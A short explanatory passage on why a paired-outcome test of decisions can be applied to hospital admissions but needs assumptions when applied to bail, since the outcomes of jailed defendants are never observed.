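The test also requires knowing the outcomes of both patients in a pair, whatever the doctor decided. A hospital may be able to judge afterwards whether admitted and discharged patients needed a bed. A court can't know how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so applying the test to bail would require assumptions about their behavior.
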